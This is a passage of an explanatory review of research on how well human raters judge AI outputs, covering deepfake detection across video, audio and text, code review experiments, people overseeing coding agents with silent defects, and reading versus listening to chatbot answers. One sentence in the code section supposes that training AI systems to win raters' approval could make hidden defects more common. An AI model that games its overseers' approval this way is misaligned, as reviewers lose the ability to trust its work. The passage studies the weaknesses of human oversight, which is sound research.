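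People in these three experiments knew they were looking for fakes. The fifth experiment is closer to the work of a rater checking an AI output, who is often focused on something else. Without mentioning authenticity, Groh and colleagues asked 200 people to write down what came to mind after each speech, then marked the answers that expressed suspicion. People voiced suspicion about 32.4% of fake videos with sound, 13.0% of fake audio clips and 7.3% of fake transcripts. For genuine speeches the figures were 6.0%, 8.6% and 4.8%. Video helped far more than audio, but unprompted viewers still voiced no suspicion about two thirds of the fake videos.

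### Real footage can make a false voice more believable

The fourth experiment shows people using the realism heuristic. Groh and colleagues had an actor record the words of 16 genuine speeches, then asked 206 people whether the voice they heard was the president's or an actor's. People sometimes heard only the sound and sometimes also saw the real footage of the speech.

Overall accuracy was 80% with or without the footage, but people made different mistakes. They recognised about 85% of the actor's recordings from sound alone and about 75% with the footage, while for the president's recordings the figure rose from about 76% to about 84%. If calling a voice an actor's counts as flagging a fake, d' was 1.72 with sound alone and 1.68 with footage, so sensitivity barely changed. The bias c moved from −0.17 to 0.17, towards "authentic". People trusted the voice more when they saw the footage,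 even though it was always real and fitted both voices, and so gave no evidence about who was speaking.

An extra channel therefore seems to help raters when it contains flaws they can notice, and to mislead them when it is flawless and the fault is elsewhere. *As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern. Participants identified 49% of clips in which both picture and sound were synthetic, but only 43.4% of clips with synthetic pictures and authentic sound.

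Earlier evidence for the realism heuristic is mixed. Groh and colleagues cite one experiment in which people found three false news stories more credible as videos than as text or audio. They also cite Barari and colleagues (2021), who used six deepfakes and nine genuine videos of politicians and found no difference between media in how well people told true from false. With so few items, one unusual video can determine the result.

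People may also come to trust video less as they see more AI-generated footage. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, a 2026 study of 100 people, half first watched AI-generated videos and half watched human-made ones. Both groups then watched human-made videos, and the realistic AI videos had disrupted people's confidence in authentic ones.

### What viewers miss when they cannot hear

*What I See is What I Hear* (Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of sound by comparing people who differ in how much they can hear. Each of the 80 participants judged 30 clips, some genuine and others with false sound, false pictures or both.

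When only the sound was false, hearing participants caught 90.3% of the fakes and hard-of-hearing participants 90.0%. Users of cochlear implants, devices that stimulate the auditory nerve directly, caught 79.4%. Deaf participants without implants caught 41.2%, and they flagged genuine clips about as often, so they could not tell fake clips from genuine ones. When sound and picture were both false, accuracy in all four groups was between 84% and 87%.

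These groups were small, with 17 deaf participants, and may differ in more than their hearing. But the contrast between the two kinds of fake is hard to explain except by access to the evidence. Pasternak and colleagues distinguish cues that a person could perceive but misses from cues in a channel that the person can't inspect. A rater who reads a transcript of a spoken answer can't inspect the voice, so even careful reading won't reveal a fault that the transcript omits.

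### Studies in which people did little better than guess

Groh and colleagues' participants did well with video, but in other studies people performed close to chance in every medium. Cooke and colleagues asked 1,276 people to scroll through images and clips as fast as they would normally browse social media. Accuracy was 49.4% for images, 50.7% for silent video, 53.7% for audio and 54.5% for video with sound. The last figure is not strictly comparable with the others, because participants had four possible answers for these clips, which distinguished false pictures from false sound, and only 15 of the 38 clips were entirely authentic.

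A better comparison uses 30 clips that one group saw with sound and another saw without it. Accuracy was 55.9% with sound and 50.7% without, so sound helped, as it did in Groh and colleagues' experiments, but only by about five points.

A strong bias could be hiding some ability behind these figures. Over all media, participants correctly identified 38.8% of synthetic items and 64.6% of authentic ones. With a synthetic item as the thing to detect, the hit rate is 0.388 and the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.646 = 0.354. Then

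d' = z(0.388) − z(0.354) = −0.285 + 0.375 = 0.09

c = −½(−0.285 − 0.375) = 0.33

Participants leaned towards "authentic", but their main difficulty was telling authentic items from fakes. Even an unbiased rater with a d' of 0.09 would be right only 52% of the time, so a lower threshold for raising a flag would have brought more false alarms and almost no gain in accuracy.

This calculation is only illustrative because the percentages pool very different judgments. About half of the judgments concerned images, on which people did worst. Pooling people who are biased toward different answers also tends to understate their sensitivity.

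For *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China. Each person judged only one medium: recorded sentences, photographs of faces or short news articles. Half the items were AI-generated, though participants did not know the proportion.

| | United States | Germany | China |
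|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 50.6% | 59.2% | 51.7% |
| Images | 48.6% | 45.9% | 49.9% |
| Text | 51.5% | 54.5% | 52.5% |

The highest figure, for German audio, may be weak evidence about audio as a medium, because Frank and colleagues thought the German synthetic voice sounded more robotic and noisier than the others. Without that figure, the average for each medium in each country is within about five points of guessing. Participants also leaned strongly towards answering "human". Americans gave that answer for 74% of the human voices and 72% of the synthetic ones.

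The researchers expected text to be the least convincing medium, but found that audio was. Any comparison between media is partly a comparison between the programs that produced the items, and the researchers suggest that these programs had unequal tasks. The language model could continue a headline in many acceptable ways, whereas the speech system had to read a fixed sentence with believable pitch and rhythm. The language model was also far larger and was trained on far more data.

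### Which medium is hardest to judge

In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated from human-made content. Most found accuracy near chance. People did better than chance in all three results for voices, three of seven for images and two of 24 for text. Ramos concludes that voices are easier to recognise than images, and images easier than text.

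That ranking is less reliable than it looks. Ramos did not pool the results because the studies differed too much, and calculated the margin of error from the number of raters. Eleven of the 20 text-only studies had 21 raters or fewer, while the smallest study of voices or images had 34. In one text study, two raters of application statements were 97% and 99% accurate, but this method cannot count a result from two people as better than chance. Small panels may therefore explain why text did badly in the count. The texts were also often technical, such as radiology reports and exam questions, which leave little room for a human author's style. The review does not cover video as a separate category.

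The International AI Safety Report (2026) supports this view, saying that AI-generated combinations of video, audio and text appear easier to detect than AI-generated text or audio alone. It also cites a study of audio alone, in which people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time.

In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) had the same 172 people judge both faces and voices, which avoided one weakness of most comparisons. Each face stayed on screen for 2.75 seconds, the average length of the voice clips, and each clip could be played only once. Participants were right about 65.5% of faces and 54.0% of voices, the reverse of Ramos's order. The average d' was 0.85 for faces and 0.20 for voices.

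This result may again depend on the generators, and the order might change back with a different pair of programs. The voices were clones of particular speakers, made with ElevenLabs software, and listeners find clones harder to recognise as artificial than generic synthetic voices. The faces came from Adobe Firefly, an image generator, and participants who relied on the smoothness of the skin did better.

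Two other findings matter more for oversight. People who did well at the face task were hardly better than others at the voice task, and scores on one explained only 2% of the variation in scores on the other. Participants were also about equally confident in both tasks, but their confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only with faces. With voices it was slightly misleading, so asking listeners to mark the clips they were unsure of would not have picked out their mistakes.

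*Is this real?* found that people had more trouble detecting deepfake images than deepfake videos, and tended to take the images for real. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), people held live video conversations with AI agents. The tone and pattern of the voice were the second most common cue they used to recognise the agent, even though they rated the sound as its most realistic part.

### Why the results differ so much

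The studies that report both kinds of error allow a comparison on one scale.

| Study and material | Fakes caught | Genuine items accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groh and colleagues: video with an actor's voice, feedback given | 87% | 85% | 2.16 | −0.04 |
| Groh and colleagues: improved video with an actor's voice, no feedback | 83% | 86% | 2.03 | 0.06 |
| Groh and colleagues: improved video with a synthetic voice, no feedback | 72% | 86% | 1.66 | 0.25 |
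| Ivory and colleagues: faces | 57% | 74% | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Ivory and colleagues: voices | 51% | 56% | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Cooke and colleagues: all media | 39% | 65% | 0.09 | 0.33 |

The figures for Ivory and colleagues are averages of individual participants' scores, with the sign of c reversed to match the other figures. Those come from pooled percentages.

Feedback and knowing the share of fakes explain little of the gap. Groh and colleagues gave participants feedback and told them the share of fakes in their first experiment, but not in their second. They also improved the fakes for the second experiment, yet d' for videos with an actor's voice fell only from 2.16 to 2.03. In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 0.12 percentage points with each speech a person judged, or about four points over the whole series.

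Familiarity with the speakers probably matters more. Nearly everyone who took part will have heard Trump and Biden many times, while Cooke and colleagues deliberately chose obscure material so that people would have to rely on what they saw and heard. Someone who knows a voice can compare a recording with their memory of it, much as listeners in a BS.1116 test can compare a clip with the original. None of these studies tested this explanation by comparing famous and unknown speakers under otherwise equal conditions. Cooke and colleagues did find a related effect with languages. Participants correctly judged 54.5% of clips in a language they spoke fluently and 51.3% of clips in other languages.

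The studies also differed in pace. Cooke and colleagues used clips of five to six seconds and reminded people to keep to their browsing speed. Groh and colleagues, in their later experiments, made people watch or listen for at least 15 seconds before answering.

The older figures are an unsafe guide to current AI outputs because the generators tested were older. Frank and colleagues collected their data in mid-2022, using faces from StyleGAN2, articles from GPT-3 and voices from Tacotron 2. Cooke and colleagues used material made before 2024, and the best fakes in Groh and colleagues' experiments date from 2023. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) reported in *Warning* that listeners caught 73% of speech deepfakes. Three years later, Ivory and colleagues' listeners caught 51% of voice clones, although the voices and the task were different.

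In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) kept the medium and the subjects constant and changed only the generator. They showed 136 people the kind of photographs customers send with complaints, such as damaged parcels and spoiled food, and asked them to tell real ones from versions made by six recent image generators. Overall accuracy was 64.8%, but for the two strongest generators it was 48.5% and 51.0%, no better than guessing.

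Results for video vary just as widely. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, had 87 people judge 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips. People recognised 79% of the clips a program had made by animating a still image as AI-generated, but 43% of those it had made from a written description. This 36-point gap within one medium is larger than the 29-point gap between transcripts and video with sound in Groh and colleagues' first experiment. There were only six clips for each method, so a few unusually good or bad ones could have moved the figures.

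*DF26* (2026), the newest counterpart to the presidential speeches, contains 271 real videos of people speaking in public and 2,420 generated by seven recent video models. People were near chance at telling real from fake. In a study from the same year, Pasternak and colleagues' hearing participants were right 88% of the time, but the fakes were mostly altered recordings, in which a new voice or mouth had to fit material from the original. A fully generated scene may have no such join to notice. The presidential deepfakes also had joins, so part of video's large advantage in those experiments may come from how the fakes were made, and it could disappear as fully generated scenes replace altered footage.

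Sound and movement are still useful evidence as long as generators make mistakes in them, and how useful they are depends on how many mistakes remain. That suits a rater who is judging whether a voice sounds natural, because a voice without audible flaws deserves a high score.

### Spotting a fake and judging what it says

In most oversight, raters judge the quality of an output, not its authenticity. A rater who compares two chatbot answers already knows that an AI system wrote them, and has to decide which is more accurate, safer or more useful. Raters can't tell whether a recording is accurate just from knowing whether it is authentic, because a synthetic narrator can give correct instructions for wiring a plug and a genuine film of an electrician can show the wrong terminal. In Groh and colleagues' experiments, "authentic" was the right answer for a speech the president had really given,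 whether or not anything in it was true.

The cues that reveal a fake, such as lip movements and breathing, are often useless for judging whether the claims in a recording are correct. Sound and movement are better evidence when they are part of what the rater has to check. A video of the plug shows which wire goes where, and the tone of a spoken apology may make kind words sound sarcastic. In such cases a rater with only a transcript would miss the fault, so the argument for richer media doesn't depend on deepfakes.

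People can also judge quality without knowing who or what produced the work, and those who do know may still be misled by its style. Ramos notes that evaluators often failed to recognise AI-generated application statements and manuscripts, and often rated them above human ones. He questions whether telling them apart should matter, and whether polished writing was ever a good sign of a candidate's suitability.

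An added channel can even make raters worse at judging truth. Groh and colleagues cite experiments in which photographs led people to believe false claims, though the photographs gave no evidence for them, and to think they knew more than they did. A rater who sees a fluent but wrong answer beside a realistic picture of its subject may judge it less accurately than one who sees only the text.

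## The view that what has to be checked matters more than the medium: the case of code

On the third view, raters err mainly because some claims are hard to verify, and the medium changes this very little. A rater who knows when a war ended will catch a wrong date whether she reads it or hears it, but she may miss a subtle statistical mistake in any medium.

Researchers on scalable oversight imply this view more than they argue for it. Bowman and colleagues' definition suggests that the problem lies in the gap in skill between a system and its supervisors, and that gap would be just as wide if the system spoke its answers.

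Code is the best case for the view because it avoids most of the problems that sound and video pose for raters. Reviewers can search a program, compare its versions and run it, yet individuals usually missed most of the defects in the laboratory experiments that Panko reviewed. If the medium were the main source of error, they should have missed few. This is good evidence that a convenient medium is not enough to make review reliable. It is weaker evidence that the medium makes no difference, because the experiments did not test whether people could find the same defects by listening.

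Code reviewers seldom read whole programs. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) describes the usual practice, in which developers other than the author check a change, without running the software, before it is added to the main code. The author submits a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes to one or more files. A tool such as GitHub displays the old lines next to the new ones, with a few unchanged lines around them. The reviewer then accepts the change, rejects it or asks for more work.

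### Local and delocalised defects

A *local defect* is visible in one place. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) planted one in a function that sets a shop's discounts. According to the comment above the code, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get 10% off. The code, slightly simplified, gives the discount only `if level > 2 and level < 5`, so a customer at level 2 pays full price. The `>` should be `>=`, which a reviewer can work out from the comment and the line beneath it.

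A *delocalised defect* has parts that lie in different places. Suppose a delivery company's program has one file that looks up a parcel's weight and another that charges £2 a kilogram. A developer changes the first file to give the weight in grams. A 3-kilogram parcel now has a weight of 3,000, and the second file charges £6,000 for it instead of £6. Neither file contains a line that is wrong by itself. To find the defect, a reviewer has to notice the new unit in the first file and remember or check which unit the second file uses. The second file may not appear in the review, because the developer didn't change it.

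### Working memory and delocalised defects

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, tested whether people with more working memory are better at finding delocalised defects. Fifty developers, 46 of them professionals, each reviewed three changes to a text editor. They saw 31 lines of new code in the smallest change, and 233 and 490 in the other two. The changes contained 22 defects, most of them added by the researchers, and six were delocalised. In one of these six, a line passed two column numbers to a function in the wrong order.

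Afterwards, 45 participants took a memory test in which they did sums and had to recall a letter that appeared after each one. People with higher scores tended to find more of the delocalised defects, though the association was moderate and other factors influenced it. There was almost no association for other kinds of defect.

The contrast between the two results matters more than either alone. Working memory is a component of general intelligence, but if the high scorers had simply been better reviewers, they should have found more local defects too. The researchers compared people who already differed in working memory, and did not change anyone's memory load. Six defects are also a small sample of what can go wrong in a program. Baum and colleagues add that because the association is limited, reviewers with average abilities can still do valuable work.

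The experiment also tested the effect of a change's size. The researchers planted the same kind of delocalised defect, a pair of swapped values, in the small change and one of the large ones. Reviewers did significantly better with the small change. Everyone reviewed it first, so they were fresher when they read it, though they also knew the program less well.

### Where a file appears in the review

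Code stays on the screen, but people still have to read it in some order. Bacchelli (2022) reports that in more than half of reviews, the reviewer started with the file the tool listed first, and that almost 40% of moves between files went to the next file in the list. Most tools list files alphabetically, so when a reviewer reaches a file depends largely on its name.

Fregnan and colleagues first analysed 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects. Files listed later in a pull request received fewer comments, even after the researchers controlled for the number of changed lines and whether the file was a test. They also ran an experiment because a reviewer may read a file carefully and have nothing to say.

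In it, 106 developers reviewed a change of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long. One file contained the discount defect. Another lacked a `break` statement, so after charging the shipping rate for the United Kingdom, the program also charged the rate for unlisted countries. The researchers put one of these files first and the other last, and swapped them for about half the participants.

When the discount defect was in the first file, 34 of 56 people (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it was in the last file. The researchers report this as a 64% drop in the odds of finding it, from 34:22 to 18:32. For the missing `break`, the figures were 52% in the first file and 43% in the last, a difference that could be due to chance.

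Participants kept the first file on the screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Afterwards, 73% said that the position of the discount defect had not influenced whether they found it.

This result counts against the view that only the difficulty of verification matters. The discount defect was as hard to verify in the fifth file as in the first, and a reviewer needed nothing from the other files to see it. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that attention declines over a list, or that reviewers exhaust their working memory on the early files. Under either explanation, reviewing the code had some of the drawbacks of a sequential medium even though the code was static.

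Two studies from 2026 examine how much file order matters outside an experiment. The first, *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), surveyed 1,355 developers in 67 countries. Only 10.2% thought alphabetical order was best, 57.6% said it made them switch context more often, and 63.9% were concerned that it might cause them to miss bugs. These are opinions, and Fregnan and colleagues' participants show that reviewers can be poor judges of how order affects their own work.

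In the second study, *Does Order Matter?* (2026), Rahman, Codabux and Roy looked for the effect in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change it was a bug fix, which they inferred from words such as "fix" and "crash" in the developers' notes. The share of files counted this way rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for files in thirtieth.

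That effect is tiny, and it may not come from reviewers' attention at all. On average, the files with bugs were only 0.04 standard deviations further down the list than the others. Only large pull requests have a thirtieth file, and pull requests with more than twenty files had bug rates above 59%, so part of the rise may reflect the size of the change. Files late in the alphabet may also differ in kind, since names that begin with "test" come near the end. By the measure used, 57% of all files contained a missed bug, so it probably counts many later fixes that no reviewer could have foreseen.

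Reviewers in real projects also do not always follow the order of the list. *Breaking the Alphabet* cites an analysis of over 23,000 pull requests, which found that reviewers commented out of alphabetical order in 44.6% of them. The experiment shows that position can matter a good deal for some defects, but the project histories suggest that its average effect is small.

The histories show a clearer pattern for size. With each additional file in a pull request, the odds that any given file received a comment fell by about 8.7%. Files with more comments were also no less likely to need a bug fix later, so a manager can't take many comments as proof of a thorough check.

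### The older advice on speed and size

Software engineers limited reviewers' pace and workload long before these experiments. In 1976, Michael Fagan described a formal inspection method in which people met in person and worked through the code with checklists. Panko's range of 100 to 200 lines an hour belongs to this tradition.

Most of the evidence behind such limits comes from records like Kemerer and Paulk's, in which slower reviewers found more defects. But a reviewer may move quickly because the code is simple, or slow down because she has found something, so these records can't fully separate the effect of speed from its causes.

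Baum and colleagues note that code review guidelines, including the advice to keep changes small, generally rest on interviews and observation of working developers. The earlier evidence they cite includes a 1997 study of industrial design inspections by Raz and Yaung, who found that inspectors detected a larger share of defects when they had less to inspect. Baum and colleagues knew of no detailed data from a controlled experiment on reviews of code changes, so they included change size in their own experiment.

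Participants in the newer experiments worked much faster than the old limits allow. At 200 lines an hour, reviewing the 754 lines in Baum and colleagues' three changes would take nearly four hours. The typical participant took 84 minutes, which is about 540 lines an hour even if they spent all of that time reading. In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, reviewing a file of about 45 lines in 8.6 minutes works out to 315 lines an hour, and in 6.1 minutes to 440. The screen could show two files at once, so the real pace may have been higher. In both experiments, reviewers might have missed fewer defects had they kept to the old limits.

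How reviewers divide their time also matters. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes two eye-tracking experiments in which people first scanned the whole code and then went back to individual lines. In the second, by Sharif, Falcone and Maletic (2012), those who spent longer on the scan found the defect sooner. A listener can't easily scan a recording first, because skimming it takes almost as long as hearing it.

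### What running the code and writing tests add

Reading code and running it tend to uncover different defects. *Does Order Matter?* cites a study in which 75% of the defects reviewers found would make the program harder to change later but didn't affect what it did. Tests don't reveal these defects, because the program still gives the right results.

A test is better at revealing wrong results. In the parcel example, anybody who runs the whole program and looks at the bill will see that £6,000 is absurd. But developers often test each file separately, and those tests may miss the error. A test of the charging file would supply a weight of 3 directly and check for a charge of £6, while a test of the weighing file would check for 3,000. Both would pass because the defect is in how the files connect.

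A smaller error in the bill might go unnoticed in the full run as well. Suppose the developer had changed the weight to include the packaging, although the company charges for the contents alone. The bill would rise from £6 to perhaps £6.20. Each file would look reasonable and pass its tests, and a person who ran the program would have no reason to object unless she knew the company's rule.

Even with a single short function, the choice of test can decide whether a reviewer finds the defect. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had people check a billing function that was supposed to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges, but the function ignored refunds. Three possible tests, using invented amounts, would give the following results.

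| Test | Correct balance | Balance with the defect | Does the test reveal the defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approved charge of £50 | £50 | £50 | No |
| An approved charge of £50 and a cancelled charge of £20 | £50 | £50 | No |
| An approved charge of £50 and a refund of £50 | £0 | £50 | Yes |

The second test is sensible and relevant to the task, but it checks a part of the function that works. A reviewer would choose the third only if they suspected that the function might mishandle refunds.

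Other defects get past both readers and tests because they appear only under rare conditions. Baum and colleagues planted one that could stall the program when several of its processes ran at the same time, and a short trial may never trigger it. A misunderstanding of the requirements also survives if the same person or AI system wrote both the program and its tests. Training AI systems to write code that wins raters' approval could make such defects more common.

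Tests can also help by giving the reviewer an easier question to answer. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) describe a request for a function that recognises lowercase letters joined by an underscore. An AI system may produce a program that correctly accepts "aa_bb" but also accepts "aa_bb_cc", which the user did not intend. A reviewer could easily overlook this in the code. The researchers' tool asks the user whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc" and discards the programs that don't match the answer.

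In a study with 15 programmers, those who used the tool were significantly more likely to judge AI-written code correctly, and they reported less mental effort. This supports the view that what has to be checked matters more than the medium, because the medium was always code and only the question changed. Part of the gain may have come from discarding programs, which left fewer wrong ones to judge. The method also depends on the user knowing the right answer to each small question, which is Panko's oracle problem again.

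### People overseeing a coding agent

A *coding agent* is an AI system that plans, writes and tests a program with little help, leaving a person to decide whether the result is acceptable. Human checks are common for agents in general. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

Dissanayake and colleagues studied how well people do this. Each of their 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed an automatic check, and in two it had a *silent defect*, which the check did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee a correct program.

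Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a result. They were mostly unaware of their failures. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than trust the automatic check, such as running an example or questioning the agent. But in 23 cases their checks were generic, like asking the agent to review its own code. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They misread that evidence five times. The most common problem was never asking the question that would have revealed the defect.

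The proportion of defects that people fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in the billing task. This range is the clearest evidence for the third view. All six tasks were short functions in the same language and editor, so the medium can't explain it. With only about a dozen attempts at each silent defect, the exact percentages are unreliable, but a gap of 67 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

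Skill made a difference too, as that view predicts. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference.

People also improved once they knew they had missed something. After three tasks, the researchers told participants how their programs had performed, and the share of silent defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants' extra checks became more relevant but no more frequent. An obvious failure seemed to help as well, though perhaps only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a program that had failed the automatic check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so this result is tentative.

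A reviewer can also ask an AI system to explain the code. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, measured how much attention this takes. Twenty computer science students read six pieces of Java code, from about 30 to about 70 lines long, and could ask Google's Gemini about three of them. As they worked, they had to press a button each time a small motor on their shoulder or arm vibrated, which happened every three to five seconds. People respond more slowly when their main task demands more attention.

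The students' reactions were 11.2% slower with AI help, but their ratings of their own workload did not change significantly. Their reactions were still 6.9% slower during the quiz that followed, when Gemini was no longer available. They understood the code equally well in both conditions, scoring 3.22 out of 4 with help and 3.23 without, but the questions were too easy to rule out a benefit with harder code.

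The added load may come from having to read and compare a second source, rather than from anything specific to AI. White and colleagues excluded the moments when students were typing, because typing would have delayed the button press. They did not plant any defects, so the experiment doesn't show that AI explanations make reviewers miss more defects. It shows that reviewers' own reports of effort are a poor measure of it, which also weakens the finding that Fakhoury and colleagues' participants felt less strain. About a quarter of the students' comments described reading the explanation instead of the code, and a reviewer who does that is no longer checking the code itself.

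It is less clear how often anybody reviews AI-written code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed public projects on GitHub. Of the agent-written pull requests, 40.1% were examined by nobody except the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. But the share of accepted agent-written requests with no human review at all fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the usual share for human-written requests.

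This contrasts with the company described earlier, where human review became less common, and with the reviewers who commented less as they gained experience. The researchers warn that their conclusions depend on how they classify the developer who started the agent. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

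### How much of the difficulty is memory after all

Supporters of the memory view can accept nearly all of this evidence and still draw a different conclusion. A delocalised defect is hard to find because the reviewer must remember one part of the code while looking at another, and Baum and colleagues found the link with working memory for just these defects. So how hard a claim is to verify depends partly on how far apart the pieces of evidence are. If a tool displayed the two lines of the parcel program together, one returning grams and the other charging by the kilogram, the defect would become almost local.

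Baum and colleagues based their advice for review tools on the same idea. They recommend grouping related parts of a change and giving information before the reviewer needs it, and they treat two parts as closest when both are visible at once. Checklists may similarly help because the reviewer no longer has to remember what to look for. Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, reports a University of Zurich study in which checklists made the search for errors more efficient. Finding even the silent defects may have required some memory, since participants had to open the list of requirements separately from the code and compare the two.

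The direct evidence for this reply is thin. Baum and colleagues gave reviewers the parts of a code change in either a good order or a deliberately bad one, and could not reliably conclude that order affected how many defects people found per hour. They had fewer participants than planned, so they may have missed a modest effect. They also cite earlier experiments by Dunsmore and colleagues, who designed a way of reading code to catch delocalised defects and found no significant increase in the share of these defects that reviewers detected.

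Memory also doesn't explain many of the errors. Sixteen of the 22 defects in Baum and colleagues' experiment were not delocalised, and reviewers' memory scores were almost unrelated to whether they found those. The people who produced proof of a silent defect and misread it had the evidence on screen.

The two views differ more in their predictions for other media. If a speaker gives a dose in milligrams in the third minute of a recording and in grams in the fortieth, the recording has a delocalised defect too. A reader can search for the first figure, but a listener has to remember it. If memory is the main difficulty, listeners should do much worse than readers at catching contradictions of this kind, but only slightly worse at catching a mistake that fits into one sentence. If difficulty of verification matters most, the gap should be small for both.

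## Whether the same words are judged differently when heard and when read

Spoken material usually differs from written material in wording and length, so a difference between listeners' and readers' judgments may have little to do with sound. Broukhim and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both groups chatbot answers with identical wording. Their experiment is the most direct test of whether the medium changes people's judgments.

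### One hundred pairs of answers

The answers came from PRISM, a public collection of conversations in which people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and scored the replies. Broukhim and colleagues picked 100 pairs of answers, each pair from two models replying to the same message. A speech program read all 200 answers in one neutral voice, and the researchers replaced any recording that had an audible fault. In a quarter of the pairs, one answer was at least 449 characters longer than the other, so the researchers could test the known preference for long answers. They left out anything that might offend or distress, so the results don't cover judgments of harmful content.

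They recruited 106 people in the United States and randomly assigned them to read or listen. Twelve failed an attention check by preferring a nonsensical answer to a sensible one, which left 48 readers and 46 listeners. Each person judged up to 20 pairs of answers. Both groups read the earlier conversation as text, then received the two answers one after the other. Listeners could replay a clip after hearing it in full, and readers could reread. Participants scored each answer from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number, then chose a winner or declared a tie.

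| | Listening | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one rater's score (ICC) | 0.312 | 0.241 |
| Reliability of the average of about nine raters | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Average time for one pair | 136 seconds | 79 seconds |
| Average length of a session | 47 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Difficulty, as rated by participants (1 to 5) | 2.50 | 2.45 |
| Average gap between the two scores when a rater chose a winner | 28 points | 42 points |

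Listeners were slightly more consistent than readers, though the difference could be due to chance. This counts against the view that listening strains memory, at least for clips of about a minute or less. If listeners had forgotten much of the first answer by the end of the second, their scores should have contained more random error.

### Where the nine-rater figures come from

On average, 9.2 listeners and 8.9 readers scored each answer. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives:

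listening: (9.2 × 0.312) / (1 + 8.2 × 0.312) = 2.87 / 3.56 = 0.81

reading: (8.9 × 0.241) / (1 + 7.9 × 0.241) = 2.14 / 2.90 = 0.74

The panel figures are therefore not independent evidence. They follow from the single-rater figures and are just as uncertain.

By the same formula, a reliability of 0.8 requires nine listeners or 13 readers. At the average pace, that is a total of 20 minutes of listening or 17 of reading for each pair. If the two media are equally reliable, nine readers would be enough, and reading would take 12 minutes.

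### Order, length and drift

Raters scored the second answer about 2.6 points higher than the first. ITU's rules for listening tests are meant to limit this recency effect. Broukhim and colleagues found no evidence that it was stronger in listeners than in readers, which suggests that it comes from seeing or hearing answers in sequence. But their experiment was too small to rule out a difference of two or three points between the media, which would be about as large as the effect. Listeners went back to the first clip after hearing the second in 23% of trials. The researchers varied the order between raters so that the effect would cancel out in the averages, but it still influences individual choices.

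Both groups preferred longer answers, but readers did so more. An answer one standard deviation longer than average earned 4.9 extra points from readers and 3.5 from listeners, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Readers can see at a glance how much an answer contains and may take the amount as a sign of quality, whereas listeners have to sit through the whole answer.

Average scores stayed level over the 20 trials, although people in both groups worked faster as they went on. Broukhim and colleagues attribute the speed to practice and conclude that sessions of up to an hour are workable in either medium. The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because level averages show only that raters did not become more generous or more severe. A rater who had stopped paying attention could also keep giving scores of about 75.

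Listeners differed more clearly from readers in how they used the scale. Their scores averaged seven points higher than those the original PRISM participants had given, while readers' scores were almost the same as the originals. Listeners also left smaller gaps between the winning and losing scores, with a median of 20 points compared with 34 for readers. A developer who counted a pair as decided only when the scores differed by at least 30 points would therefore discard more than half of the listeners' choices but fewer than half of the readers'.

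The flat synthetic voice may have caused part of this. In a follow-up with 30 of the prompts, new listeners heard the answers in one of three other voices. With the most expressive voice, the difference between the listeners' gap and the readers' gap shrank by about 61%, while with the other two it stayed roughly the same. That voice was also faster and came from a different speech program, so expressiveness is the most likely explanation but not the only possible one.

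### How two consistent groups can disagree

Listeners and readers preferred the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, close to the 50 expected by chance. Reliability within each group was 0.74 or more, as measured by the intraclass correlation. This measure compares listeners only with other listeners and readers only with other readers, so it can be high even when the two groups apply different standards.

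One prompt asked for an interesting fact about fishes. The first answer gave three facts at some length and the second gave one. Readers scored the first answer 82 and the second 48, and one complained that the second "only gave one". Listeners scored the first 58 and the second 91, and one objected that the first "went off course" by offering three. Raters' written reasons differed in the same way across the experiment, with listeners mentioning "user" and "help" more often and readers mentioning "detail" more often.

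The next two largest disagreements both involved flawed answers. In one, a user asked for a six-month professional wrestling storyline. One answer told the better story, but it crowned the champion after three months and broke off before the end. Readers gave it 45 and its rival 73, while listeners gave it 90 and its rival 73. Broukhim and colleagues think listeners missed the broken requirement because a plot's structure is harder to check over 72 seconds of narration than on a page.

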